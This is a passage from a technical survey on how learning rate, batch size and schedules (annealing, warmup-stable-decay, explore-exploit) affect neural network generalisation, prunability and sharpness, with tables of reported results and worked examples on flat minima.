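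The paper compared the effect of varying the learning rate with that of varying other settings. It also measured prunability, the fraction of test accuracy that a network keeps after losing some of its neurons or filters, averaged over pruning levels from 10% to 90%. The table gives the range of test accuracy and the highest prunability for a ResNet-18. The best accuracy and the best prunability may come from different values of the same setting.

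| Setting varied | Coloured digits: accuracy | Prunability | Photographs with digits: accuracy | Prunability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 0.80 | 24.3–47.5% | 0.69 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 0.66 | 26.0–46.2% | 0.53 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 0.75 | 25.9–46.4% | 0.67 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 71.7–89.7% | 0.76 | 24.2–47.1% | 0.62 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 72.9–90.3% | 0.86 | 24.7–46.1% | 0.85 |

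Changing the learning rate gives the highest accuracy on both datasets, but only narrowly. Changing the batch size alone comes within two points, so sampling noise could account for much of the robustness. However, changing the batch size produces less prunable networks than changing the learning rate does, and an L1 penalty produces more prunable ones. The best result on coloured digits, 94.3%, came from a high learning rate combined with an L2 penalty. The effect also depends on the network. A fully connected network's accuracy on the photographs stayed between 35.2% and 35.4% at every rate, while a ResNet-50's accuracy on images of paired digits ranged from 42% to 96%.

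The proposed explanation is that a large learning rate makes the network confidently wrong about the exceptions, the 2.5% of images that break the colour pattern. Early in training, the network relies on colour, so it gets most images right and the exceptions wrong. A large rate makes its weights and outputs grow quickly. As in the argument of Li, Wei and Ma, examples that the network already gets right have little influence on the gradient. With two classes, if the margin for the correct label is 1 for ordinary images and −1 for exceptions, the exceptions have 6.5% of the total influence on the gradient. At margins of 5 and −5, they have 79%, and to reduce the loss, the network has to stop relying on colour. At a small rate, it can keep relying on colour and memorise the exceptions.

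The paper proves that confident mistakes come to dominate the loss, but the learning rate does not appear in the proof. The claim that large rates cause this confidence relies on earlier work about the growth of weights. As further support, the paper reports that test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the training loss that came from the exceptions.

Some learning rates were high enough to improve accuracy and prunability but too low to make activations sparser, so the paper treats sparse activations as a by-product of large rates, not the cause of the improvement. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 kept nearly all the benefit of a rate of 0.1 when the rate fell to 0.001 by update 1,000, after about two epochs. Slow shrinkage over a long plateau cannot explain a benefit that arrives so early, although Chen and colleagues found further gains from high-rate training after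 10,000 updates.

### Which examples gain at the edge of stability

Unusual examples can also gain influence without sampling noise. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small fully connected network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. When sharpness first reached the stability threshold, they split the run into two copies. They kept the learning rate at 0.01 in one and halved it in the other, which raised that copy's threshold from 200 to 400. They compared the copies at equal training time ηt.

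They followed four groups of 50 images:

- typical images, close to the average of their class
- borderline images, whose nearest neighbours were split between the classes
- unusual images, which they made by shifting typical ones far away from the other class
- mislabelled images, which were typical images with the wrong label

Until the second copy reached its new threshold, the loss on unusual and mislabelled images fell faster at the original learning rate. The loss on typical and borderline images fell faster after the cut.

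Kwag and colleagues explain this with the self-stabilisation theory of Damian, Nichani and Lee. On average, the swings add a push of −(α/β)∇S to ordinary descent, with the sharpness S, α and β as in that theory. The copy with the halved rate is below its threshold and lacks this push. For a group with average loss ℓ, the push therefore reduces the loss by an extra

(α/β) ∇ℓ·∇S

per unit of training time. A group gains if changes that lower sharpness also lower its loss.

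A simpler measure is (∇ℓ·v)², where v is the sharpest direction. It equals ‖∇ℓ‖² cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the group's gradient and v, so it is large only if the gradient points along v and has not shrunk. Soon after the split, cos²φ was 0.68 for unusual images and 0.47 for mislabelled ones, but 0.09 for borderline and 0.02 for typical ones. The simpler measure ranked the groups much as the exact formula did.

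Two further experiments show that alignment and lasting gradients both matter. In one, Kwag and colleagues shifted each unusual image by the same distance but in its own random direction. The gradients of these images no longer added up along v, and most of the advantage disappeared. In the other, they replaced squared error with cross-entropy. The gradients of the unusual images still pointed along v but shrank as the network became confident about them. The mislabelled images, which the network kept misclassifying, were then the only group to gain.

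The pattern weakens with more classes. On small ImageNet pictures, unusual images did better after the learning rate cut when there were two or three classes, but every group did better when there were five or ten. Test results are preliminary. In one run on cats and dogs, borderline images dominated the sharpest direction, and the original, higher rate made the network more resistant to adversarial changes to those images. When Kwag and colleagues made the unusual images more extreme, the lower rate gave better resistance.

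### Fewer features or better ones?

All these explanations depend on errors that persist at a high learning rate, but in different ways. In diagonal linear networks and stochastic collapse, the errors sustain the sampling noise that removes weights or neurons. In Kwag and colleagues' experiments, overshooting is enough to produce the effect without this noise. The argument about confident mistakes does not require noise either, although small batches produce much of the same robustness.

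"Simpler" also has several meanings. Stochastic collapse reduces the number of distinct neurons, whereas the activation measure counts how many units respond to an input. A network can become simpler in one of these senses but not the other. On the task with 12 points, the network became simpler because units stopped responding, not because their weights went to zero. Sparse activity can even come from fitting outliers. In a small test by Kwag and colleagues, two of 50 neurons responded to most of a group of eight shifted points and to at most 1.5% of the others. Such neurons make activity sparser but help fit only a few examples.

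A simpler network is not necessarily more robust. Stochastic collapse keeps strong patterns and removes weak ones. In the coloured digits, the network picks up colour first, so collapse alone would probably favour the shortcut. The network moves from colour to shape only if the rare exceptions have more influence, as they do when it is confidently wrong about them.

But a mislabelled image is also an exception, and its gradient looks no different from that of a correctly labelled exception. This may be why mislabelled images gained from the original rate in the experiments of Kwag and colleagues. Over whole runs with mini-batches, however, You and colleagues found that a high initial rate reduced the memorisation of noisy data. Kwag and colleagues compared rates only between the two thresholds and without sampling noise, so a high rate could speed up the fitting of wrong labels at that stage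 and still reduce their memorisation over a full run.

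## How high should the learning rate start, how long should it stay there, and how should it fall?

A learning rate that is too low brings few of these benefits, and one that is too high stops the network from learning anything. Sadrtdinov and colleagues looked for the best starting rate in between. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, each at a fixed learning rate chosen from a wide range. Then they either trained each network for another 200 epochs at a low rate or averaged its weights over several further epochs. The batch size was always 128.

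Normalisation complicates such a comparison. As normalised weights grow during training, an update of the same length rotates them by a smaller angle, so the effective learning rate falls. Sadrtdinov and colleagues avoided this by making the network's output independent of the weight vector's length and keeping that length fixed.

### Just above the convergence threshold

At a constant learning rate, the network behaved in one of three ways:

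- at low rates it converged, and the training loss came close to zero
- at medium rates the loss levelled off well above zero and kept fluctuating
- at high rates the network did no better than guessing

The convergence threshold is the learning rate above which training fluctuates instead of converging. It depends on how long training lasts, and it differs from the stability threshold 2/η, which is a level of curvature.

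When training started with a learning rate below the convergence threshold, later lowering the rate or averaging the weights made almost no difference. Raising the rate could improve accuracy considerably, but only to about the level that starting at the higher rate would have given.

Starting just above the threshold gave the best final accuracy, whichever low rate came next. From there, different low rates led to solutions that were close together, with no barrier on the straight line between them. Higher starting rates within the medium range gave lower accuracy and made the result depend on the rate that followed.

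Starting with too high a learning rate does the most harm when the rate then drops straight to a low value. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues inserted 200 epochs between the two at a rate just above the convergence threshold, accuracy recovered almost to the best level. This is a practical reason to lower the rate gradually or in several cuts, because the schedule then passes through the useful range even if nobody knows where it is.

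The threshold depends on how long the network trains. With up to 20,000 epochs, the network also converged at some rates that had seemed too high after 200. It then reached about the same accuracy as networks that had started at those rates and finished at a low one. Annealing may therefore help partly by saving time. But the number of epochs needed rose so steeply with the learning rate that Sadrtdinov and colleagues think no constant rate can reach the best accuracy in a realistic training time.

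The best starting rates also made the network most selective about which features it used. In an artificial task with 16 features, each sufficient to determine the label, networks that started at low rates relied weakly and about equally on all of them, while networks that started just above the threshold relied mainly on a few. On CIFAR-10, networks that started in this same range depended more on medium-scale detail than on background colour or coarse shapes. Networks that started at still higher rates were less selective.

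An ordinary ResNet-18 with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation showed much the same pattern and reached about 95% at the best starting rates. Every run used the same batch size, so we can't tell from these experiments whether noise or the length of the updates makes these rates the best.

### Longer training needs almost the same starting rate

We might expect the best starting learning rate to fall as training gets longer, because a small rate has more time to make the same progress. Smith, Elsen and De tested this with a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, using a batch size of 64 and the same schedule as in their batch-size comparison. When they increased training 128-fold, from 50 to 6,400 epochs, the best starting rate for training loss fell 16-fold. The best starting rate for test accuracy only halved, and without batch normalisation it did not fall at all.

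That schedule halves the rate a fixed number of times, so a lower starting rate also means a lower final rate. Smith, Elsen and De therefore tuned the two separately in a second experiment. The best starting rate for test accuracy was the same for all runs longer than 400 epochs, but the best final rate fell rapidly as runs got longer. The schedule that maximised test accuracy started higher and ended lower than the one that minimised training loss. The final rate had less influence on the result, so the starting rate is more important to tune when computing time is limited.

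They conclude that early training has a best noise scale, whatever the length of the run. But at a fixed batch size, a constant best η/B is also a constant best η. Their 200-epoch runs with plain SGD are better evidence that noise plays a role, because the best learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size up to about 512. Their earlier comparison at a constant number of updates fitted this rule less well, since the best η/B varied widely between batch sizes.

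### How long should the high rate last?

In *Wide-minima Density Hypothesis and the Explore-Exploit Learning Rate Schedule*, Iyer, Thejas and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, varying how long the learning rate stayed high. They kept it at 0.1 for up to 100 epochs, then split the remaining epochs equally between 0.01 and 0.001. The accuracies are averages over four runs. The sharpness figures are averages over 50 runs and measure how far the loss can rise within a small neighbourhood, not the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

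| Epochs at 0.1 | Test accuracy | Sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.34% | 10.56 |
| 30 | 94.81% | 5.43 |
| 60 | 95.01% | 3.86 |
| 100 | 95.10% | 3.54 |

The training loss stopped falling after about 50 epochs at the high rate, but accuracy kept rising slowly. Training at 0.001 for 10,000 epochs reached only 93.9%, so extra time at a low rate did not replace time at the high rate. After 100 epochs at 0.1, extending the middle stage at 0.01 from 10 to 50 epochs also raised accuracy, from 94.78% to 95.10%.

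Iyer and colleagues explain this with their wide-minima density hypothesis, which holds that narrow minima are far more common than wide ones. At a high learning rate, training quickly leaves a narrow minimum but usually lands in another, so it needs many attempts to find a wide one, where it tends to stay. As further evidence, they repeated the 30-epoch schedule 50 times. One run reached 95.24%, which they interpret as a lucky early landing in a wide minimum.

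That run's result may be due to chance. If results were normally distributed with the four-run experiment's average of 94.81% and standard deviation of 0.15 points, the best of 50 would have about a 10% chance of being at least that high. The first 30 epochs at the high rate provide about 60% of the gain from 100 epochs, and the last 40 add less than one standard deviation.

The fall in sharpness is clearer, but it does not require jumps between separate minima. Frankle and colleagues' results suggest that similar networks settle in one linearly connected region after a few percent of training. Drift towards a flatter part of that region would also take time and reduce sharpness.

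Iyer and colleagues based the explore-exploit schedule, also called the Knee schedule, on their hypothesis. It holds the learning rate high for a set time (explore) and then lowers it linearly to zero (exploit). They compared it with the usual step schedule, linear decay from the start, and cosine decay, which lowers the rate to zero along half a cosine wave.

| Schedule | CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | ImageNet, 90 epochs |
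|---|---|---|
| Steps | 95.10% | 75.87% |
| Linear decay | 95.18% | 76.54% |
| Cosine decay | 95.23% | 76.41% |
| Explore-exploit | 95.26% | 76.71% |

The new schedule did best on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the difference between it and cosine decay was well within the variation between runs. Iyer and colleagues also argue that cosine decay beats linear decay because it keeps the rate higher in the first half of training, but linear decay did slightly better than cosine on ImageNet.

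The explore-exploit schedule had a larger advantage in shorter runs, at least for translation. On an English–German task, it took 30 epochs to reach a translation score that took cosine decay 60 and linear decay 70. The length of the explore period is an extra setting to tune, though. Fixing it at half the run removed most of the schedule's lead over linear decay on ImageNet, leaving accuracy at 76.58%.

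A higher starting rate also seemed to need a shorter explore period. In 150-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, the best length was 120 epochs at a rate of 0.03 and 30 epochs at 0.15. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a slow drift that speeds up with the learning rate.

### Annealing can help even with one minimum

Nakkiran shows that a learning rate schedule can improve generalisation even when the training loss has only one minimum. In the two-parameter example from the discussion of learning order, annealing halves the test loss when training stops at a fixed training loss ε.

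The general version of the example also shows why time at the high rate can matter. Suppose that

training loss = Σ γᵢδᵢ²

test loss = Σ λᵢδᵢ²

where δᵢ is the error in direction i and γ₁ is the largest of the γᵢ. Set the learning rate to 1/γ₁. Each update then multiplies δᵢ by 1 − 2γᵢ/γ₁. In the steepest direction the factor is −1, so the error changes sign without shrinking. In a direction with a twentieth of that curvature, the factor is 0.9, and the error takes 22 updates to fall tenfold.

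The steepest direction soon accounts for nearly all of the training loss, which then appears to have stopped falling, while the errors in the other directions continue to shrink. When the learning rate drops, the error in the steepest direction shrinks too, and training stops with a test loss of about ελ₁/γ₁. A longer plateau can therefore improve the result even if SGD never moves from one minimum to another.

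A small learning rate instead leaves most of the remaining loss in a shallow direction k, and the test loss is about ελₖ/γₖ. Annealing gives a lower test loss if λ₁/γ₁ is smaller than λₖ/γₖ, that is, if the steepest direction matters more relative to direction k in the training loss than in the test loss. If it mattered less, annealing would make the test loss worse. If there were enough data to make the training and test losses the same function, both schedules would reach the same test loss.

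Nakkiran argues that stopping early is realistic, because networks trained with cross-entropy never reach an exact minimum. But the example has only one basin, while real networks have many, and Nakkiran cites evidence that a high initial rate influences which one training reaches. The curvature of a bowl like this is also the same everywhere, so the example can't explain why sharpness fell in the experiments of Iyer and colleagues. It does show that a benefit from annealing doesn't prove training has moved from one minimum to another.

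### Increasing the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate

If annealing works by reducing noise, a larger batch should do the same job. The basis for this idea is the linear scaling rule, by which the learning rate and the batch size should change in proportion. As noted at the outset, one update at learning rate kη has k times the noise variance of k updates at η on fresh mini-batches of the same size. Making the large update's batch k times as large removes the excess, because its noise covariance is then

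(kη)² × Σ/(kB) = kη²Σ/B

which is the total for the k small updates. Both routes now use kB examples. As long as the gradient barely changes along the way, runs with the same η/B should therefore end in similar places after the same number of epochs. The noise in a single update need not be Gaussian, as Smith, Elsen and De point out, because only the total over many updates matters.

The assumption that the gradient barely changes fails when the large update is too long. On a parabola with ηa = 0.3, for example, ten small updates multiply the distance from the minimum by 0.03. One update ten times as long multiplies it by −2, which means it overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side, so repeating it diverges.

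*Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* tested the idea by training a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with three schedules. The usual schedule divided the learning rate by five at each of several points in training. The second kept the learning rate constant and multiplied the batch size by five at the same points. The third multiplied the batch size by five at the first point and cut the learning rate at the others. All three gave almost identical curves of training loss and test accuracy against epochs. This held with and without momentum, and with the Adam optimiser.

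Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, which saves time when many processors can share the work. As the table shows, the paper increased the batch size only up to 5,120, then lowered the learning rate to reduce the noise further.

| Schedule | Updates | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate cut from 0.1 | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
| Batch size raised from 128 | about 29,000 | 94.2% |
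| The same, starting at a rate of 0.5 and a batch size of 640 | under 6,500 | 94.2% |
| The same, with momentum raised from 0.9 to 0.98 and a batch size of 3,200 | under 2,500 | 93.5% |

The matching curves are strong evidence that, in this setting, annealing helps by reducing η/B, since accuracy improved just as much when the learning rate stayed at its original value. They are weaker evidence about the high-rate phase before annealing. Every schedule started at a rate of at least 0.1, so the experiment did not test whether a small learning rate with a correspondingly small batch would have done as well.

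The match is also closer than the mathematics of a parabola would suggest. Near a minimum with curvature a, SGD fluctuates with a variance proportional to

η / (B(2 − ηa))

Multiplying B by five always divides this variance by five. Dividing η by five has nearly the same effect when ηa is small, but divides the variance by about 41 when ηa is 1.8, close to the limit of 2. Cutting the learning rate also raises the stability threshold, but increasing the batch size does not. These differences had little effect on accuracy in the CIFAR-10 runs, perhaps because the steepest directions matter little for classification.

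The equivalence fails when the scaling rule pushes the learning rate too high. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* raised the initial learning rate and the batch size together, starting from 0.1 and 128. Accuracy started to fall once the learning rate passed about 0.4. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 76.1% accuracy whether the batch size stayed at 8,192 or doubled after 30 epochs. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate from the start gave only 75.0%.

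Smith, Elsen and De found the same limit by tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, with one run per combination. The learning rates for SGD with momentum are effective rates, meaning the learning rate divided by one minus the momentum coefficient.

| Batch size | Best rate, plain SGD | Accuracy | Best rate, momentum | Accuracy |
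|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 77.0% | 1 | 77.0% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 76.7% | 4 | 76.8% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 76.1% | 16 | 76.8% |

For plain SGD, the best learning rate stopped growing in proportion to batch size somewhere between batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096, and accuracy dropped. With momentum, the best rate was still proportional at 4,096. We would expect this difference if stability sets the limit. Successive gradients in a steep direction tend to have opposite signs, so they partly cancel when momentum combines them. On a parabola, momentum of 0.9 raises the highest stable effective rate 19-fold.

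Smith, Elsen and De call training with small batches noise-dominated and training with very large ones curvature-dominated. The scaling rule works only in the noise-dominated regime, and it can fail even there. For a small language model trained on text in order, the best learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. They suggest this happened because successive mini-batches were not independent.

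### Training on each example only once

All these image classifiers went through their data many times. Large language models often train on each piece of text only once, so there is no fixed training set to overfit. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether sampling noise still improves the final network in this setting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, and the language model GPT-2 small on web text. For comparison, they also trained each model with repeated passes over a small part of its data, 50,000 images for the ResNet-18 and about 100 million tokens (pieces of words) for GPT-2 small.

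With repeated data, large batches were ahead at first but eventually levelled off at a worse test loss than small ones. With fresh data, large batches stayed ahead at every number of updates. A ConvNeXt network on ImageNet behaved the same way, although that experiment used ten epochs of augmented images to approximate fresh data.

Vyas and colleagues also tested whether noise had sent the networks towards different kinds of solution. They raised the batch size for GPT-2 small from 64 to 512 after 2,880 updates. The loss dropped sharply and then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used 512 throughout, but with a delay. Similarly, after they raised the batch size for an image classifier, its individual predictions differed from those of a low-noise network no more than two low-noise networks' predictions differed from each other.

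Vyas and colleagues propose that noisy training follows roughly the same path as noiseless training, with fluctuations around it. They call this the golden path hypothesis. For a quadratic loss, they prove that the average position is exactly the same with and without noise, and that noise only adds to the expected loss.

Small batches can still be the more efficient choice, because they did better on CIFAR-5m when training was measured by images seen instead of updates. Weight decay also improved the test loss on fresh images, so the absence of a gap between training and test data does not fully explain the results.

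These experiments varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate, so they test sampling noise, not the learning rate. Finite-step effects could still make a large rate helpful in single-pass training, as they do in the linear model of Ranade and Sahai. But if noise provides no lasting benefit in single-pass training, the noise-based reasons for keeping the rate high for a long time apply mainly to training that repeats its data.

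### Language-model schedules

Developers still usually train language models with a learning rate that starts high and ends low. Cosine decay was long the standard schedule, but it requires developers to fix the length of training in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule removes this requirement. It raises the learning rate over a short warmup, holds it constant for most of training and lowers it quickly at the end. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, 2024) describes the constant phase as a main branch that can continue indefinitely. Developers can branch off at any point with a short decay to get a finished model. *Through the River* (2025) reports that large language model developers have widely adopted this schedule.

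The loss stays high during the constant phase and drops sharply during the decay. Wen explains this by picturing the loss as a steep valley with a river running along the bottom. At a high rate, the parameters swing between the valley walls, which keeps the loss high, but they also move quickly downstream. The decay reduces the swings, so the loss falls to reflect the progress already made downstream.

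A simple valley shows how this works. Let the walls have a curvature of 50 and the gradient noise across the valley a variance of 40. Let the river fall slowly enough that 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 lower the loss by 0.01. After 10,000 updates from a starting point on the river, the expected results are:

| Learning rate | Fall along the river | Height above the river | Change in loss |
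|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.100 | 0.133 | +0.033 |
| 0.001 throughout | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 0.01, then 0.001 for the last 1,000 updates | 0.091 | 0.010 | −0.081 |

The run at a constant 0.01 makes the most progress along the river but has the highest loss. Ending it with a short decay gives the best result. Using batches ten times as large for the last 1,000 updates would do about as well, with a change of −0.087, but those updates would need ten times the data. This is probably also why the loss dropped when Vyas and colleagues raised the batch size. The benefit here is faster optimisation, which doesn't require a choice between basins or a gap between training and test data.

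One practical drawback is that developers have to decide when to start the decay, and *Through the River* points out that the nearly flat loss beforehand makes the final model's quality hard to judge. They also have to choose how low the rate should go. Many use 10% of the maximum, but Bergsma and colleagues found in 2025 that decaying to zero gave better results in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text.

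Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, questioned whether pre-training should include learning rate decay at all. Developers normally fine-tune a pre-trained model on example answers to instructions, and the best model before fine-tuning may not be the best after it. Yano and colleagues trained models with one and eight billion parameters on educational web pages, at a maximum learning rate of 0.0003. They then fine-tuned each model, searching for its best fine-tuning learning rate.

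The table gives the results for the larger model. Each figure is the difference from the best result on that measure among schedules with decay. Lower is better for loss, and higher is better for the two benchmark averages.

| Pre-training schedule | Loss | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Warmup-stable-decay, to 10% | +0.019 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
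| Warmup-stable-decay, to zero | +0.014 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Linear, to 10% | +0.013 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Linear, to zero | 0.000 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Cosine, to 10% | +0.009 | −2.2 | −0.3 |
| Cosine, to zero | +0.008 | −2.3 | −0.1 |

For both models, decaying the learning rate to zero gave a lower pre-training loss than decaying it to 10% with all three types of decay. Skipping the decay gave by far the highest pre-training loss but the best results after fine-tuning, though the advantage was only 0.3 points for the smaller model.

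The advantage was clearer when Yano and colleagues added mid-training, an intermediate stage on selected high-quality data. After fine-tuning, an eight-billion-parameter model that kept a constant rate through pre-training and mid-training scored 2.5 points higher than one whose rate fell to zero during mid-training. The difference was 0.8 points for the smaller model. They report that the advantage also held for models trained on two trillion tokens.

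More decay did not always lead to worse results after fine-tuning, however. With all three schedules, the larger model scored higher after fine-tuning when the learning rate decayed to zero than when it decayed to 10%, although no decay was better still. If decay simply made a model harder to adapt, we would expect decay to zero to be the worst choice. The score after fine-tuning averages only three benchmarks, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not mean much.

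Yano and colleagues find that decay leads models into sharper regions of the loss. They attribute the advantage of skipping decay to flatter regions, which they argue make a model easier to adapt. In the river picture, fine-tuning at a low learning rate would also reduce the swings between the valley walls, much as a decay phase does, so a model that skipped the decay in pre-training may only have postponed it. This would explain why the high pre-training loss did no lasting harm, but not why these models ended up ahead.

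## Are flatter minima the reason, and when does a large learning rate hurt?

Many explanations of why large learning rates improve generalisation rely on the claims that they lead to flatter minima and that flatter minima generalise better. Even if both claims are true, we need separate evidence that flatness causes the improvement, because the learning rate changes a network in many ways at once and flatness could be a side effect of whichever change helps.

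### Do large learning rates lead to flatter minima?

The main support for this claim is the stability threshold. Full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only in minima whose sharpness is at most 2/η, but the threshold does not determine which of these minima training finds.

Measurements mostly support the claim. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Larger learning rates correlated with flatter minima, especially among networks trained with the same data augmentation.

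Below the ceiling, sampling noise can favour sharper minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. The labels are a linear function of the input plus random noise, which may be stronger in some outputs than in others. Many settings of the weights reach the lowest loss, but they differ in sharpness.

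The theory assumes that SGD minimises the loss plus the mini-batch gradient penalty of Smith, Dherin and colleagues. When the learning rate is small, this favours the minimum where the average squared length of the mini-batch gradients, called the gradient fluctuation, is lowest. These gradients do not vanish at a minimum, because the network can't fit the label noise.

A network with two layers, two inputs and two outputs shows why low fluctuation and flatness can conflict. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, and each output should equal its input. The label noise has variance 1 in the first output and σ² in the second. Hidden unit i carries input i to output i, with incoming weight 1/aᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, so the network is correct for any a₁ and a₂. For single-example gradients,

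fluctuation = 2(a₁² + σ²a₂²) + (1 + σ²)(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²)

sharpness = 2(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²)

Xu and colleagues measure sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of the largest one. When σ = 1, the two expressions are identical, and SGD selects the flattest minimum. When σ is larger, making a₁ large can reduce the fluctuation. The outgoing weight a₁ multiplies only the small error of the quiet output, while the smaller incoming weight weakens the signal that multiplies the noisy output's error. The fluctuation is lowest at a₁⁴ = (1 + σ²)/2 and a₂⁴ = (1 + 1/σ²)/2.

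| σ | Sharpness of the flattest minimum | Sharpness of the minimum SGD selects | Largest eigenvalue there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 146 | 72 |

To check that sampling noise causes this drift, Xu and colleagues switched a run with uneven label noise from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, and sharpness stopped rising. The full gradient is zero at every minimum, so full-batch descent does not move from one minimum to another.

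In this model, SGD reaches the same final sharpness whatever the initial weights. Sharpness therefore rises during training if the weights start small and falls if they start large. The direction of change during a run is a poor guide to the sharpness SGD tends towards.

More uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions in fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Xu and colleagues suggest that language data naturally have this unevenness, because a word such as "the" is much easier to predict than a noun.

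Their theory covers only small learning rates, and they leave open what happens at large ones. The stability threshold must limit the drift at some point. At a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20, so full-batch descent could not stay at the minimum selected with σ = 100, where the largest eigenvalue is 72. A large learning rate can therefore keep training out of very sharp minima even when sampling noise favours them.

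### Do flatter minima generalise better?

The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back at least to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. At a flat minimum, small errors in the weights barely change the loss, so the weights can be described less precisely, which suggests a simpler solution. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) gave the idea influential experimental support in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with the Adam optimiser, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find in a tiny box around the solution, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. The table shows the four networks trained on CIFAR images.

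| Network and data | Accuracy, small batch | Accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 9 | 925 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches gave sharper minima and lower accuracy every time, but a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. The deep CIFAR-10 network had the largest increase in sharpness in the table, about a hundredfold, and the smallest drop in accuracy. Keskar and colleagues also found that data augmentation and adversarial training narrowed the accuracy gap, although the large-batch minima remained relatively sharp.

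*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) revisited the large-batch generalisation gap, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments that traced the gap to large-batch training making fewer updates. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Smith, Elsen and De later found a gap at equal numbers of updates. These experiments changed the batch size, so they are only indirect evidence about the learning rate.

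Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection: the same function can have almost any sharpness. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged. The two-weight model of Barrett and Dherin, with output abx, has the same symmetry. For a single training example with input 1 and target 1, two of its minima are:

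| a | b | Function | Sharpness a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 100.01 |

Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can converge to the first minimum but not to the second, where sharpness exceeds the threshold of 20. Both minima give the same predictions. Dinh and colleagues prove that this kind of rescaling can make a minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp, provided its Hessian is not zero.

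One way to fix the rescaling problem is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. Adaptive sharpness does this by multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two corresponding weights. Both minima in the table then have a largest eigenvalue of 2. The corrected measure may still not predict test accuracy.

### How well does sharpness predict test results?

Early large-scale results gave some support to a link between flatness and generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or house-number images. Sharpness-based measures were among the better predictors of generalisation, while many measures based on the size of the weights did badly.

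Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger models and found little evidence that it predicts test error. In 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In 50 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the copies' errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

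The results on CIFAR-10 help explain why flatness looked like a better explanation in earlier studies. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter networks had lower test error. But across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. For vision transformers it was as low as −0.68, so the sharper ones tended to have lower test error.

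The best measure of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that in a diagonal linear network, a suitable average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights, while the worst-case version equals the largest absolute weight. If two solutions have weights (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the first is flatter by the average-case measure (3 versus 4), but the second is flatter by the worst-case measure (1 versus 3). The first solution is probably better if only one input matters, and the second if all four matter equally.

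Sharpness and complexity together explain generalisation better than sharpness alone. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of networks in which one was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often the flatter, simpler one had the larger gap between test and training loss. With suitable measures, the two factors together explained generalisation well across many architectures, datasets and training methods, though not in every case.

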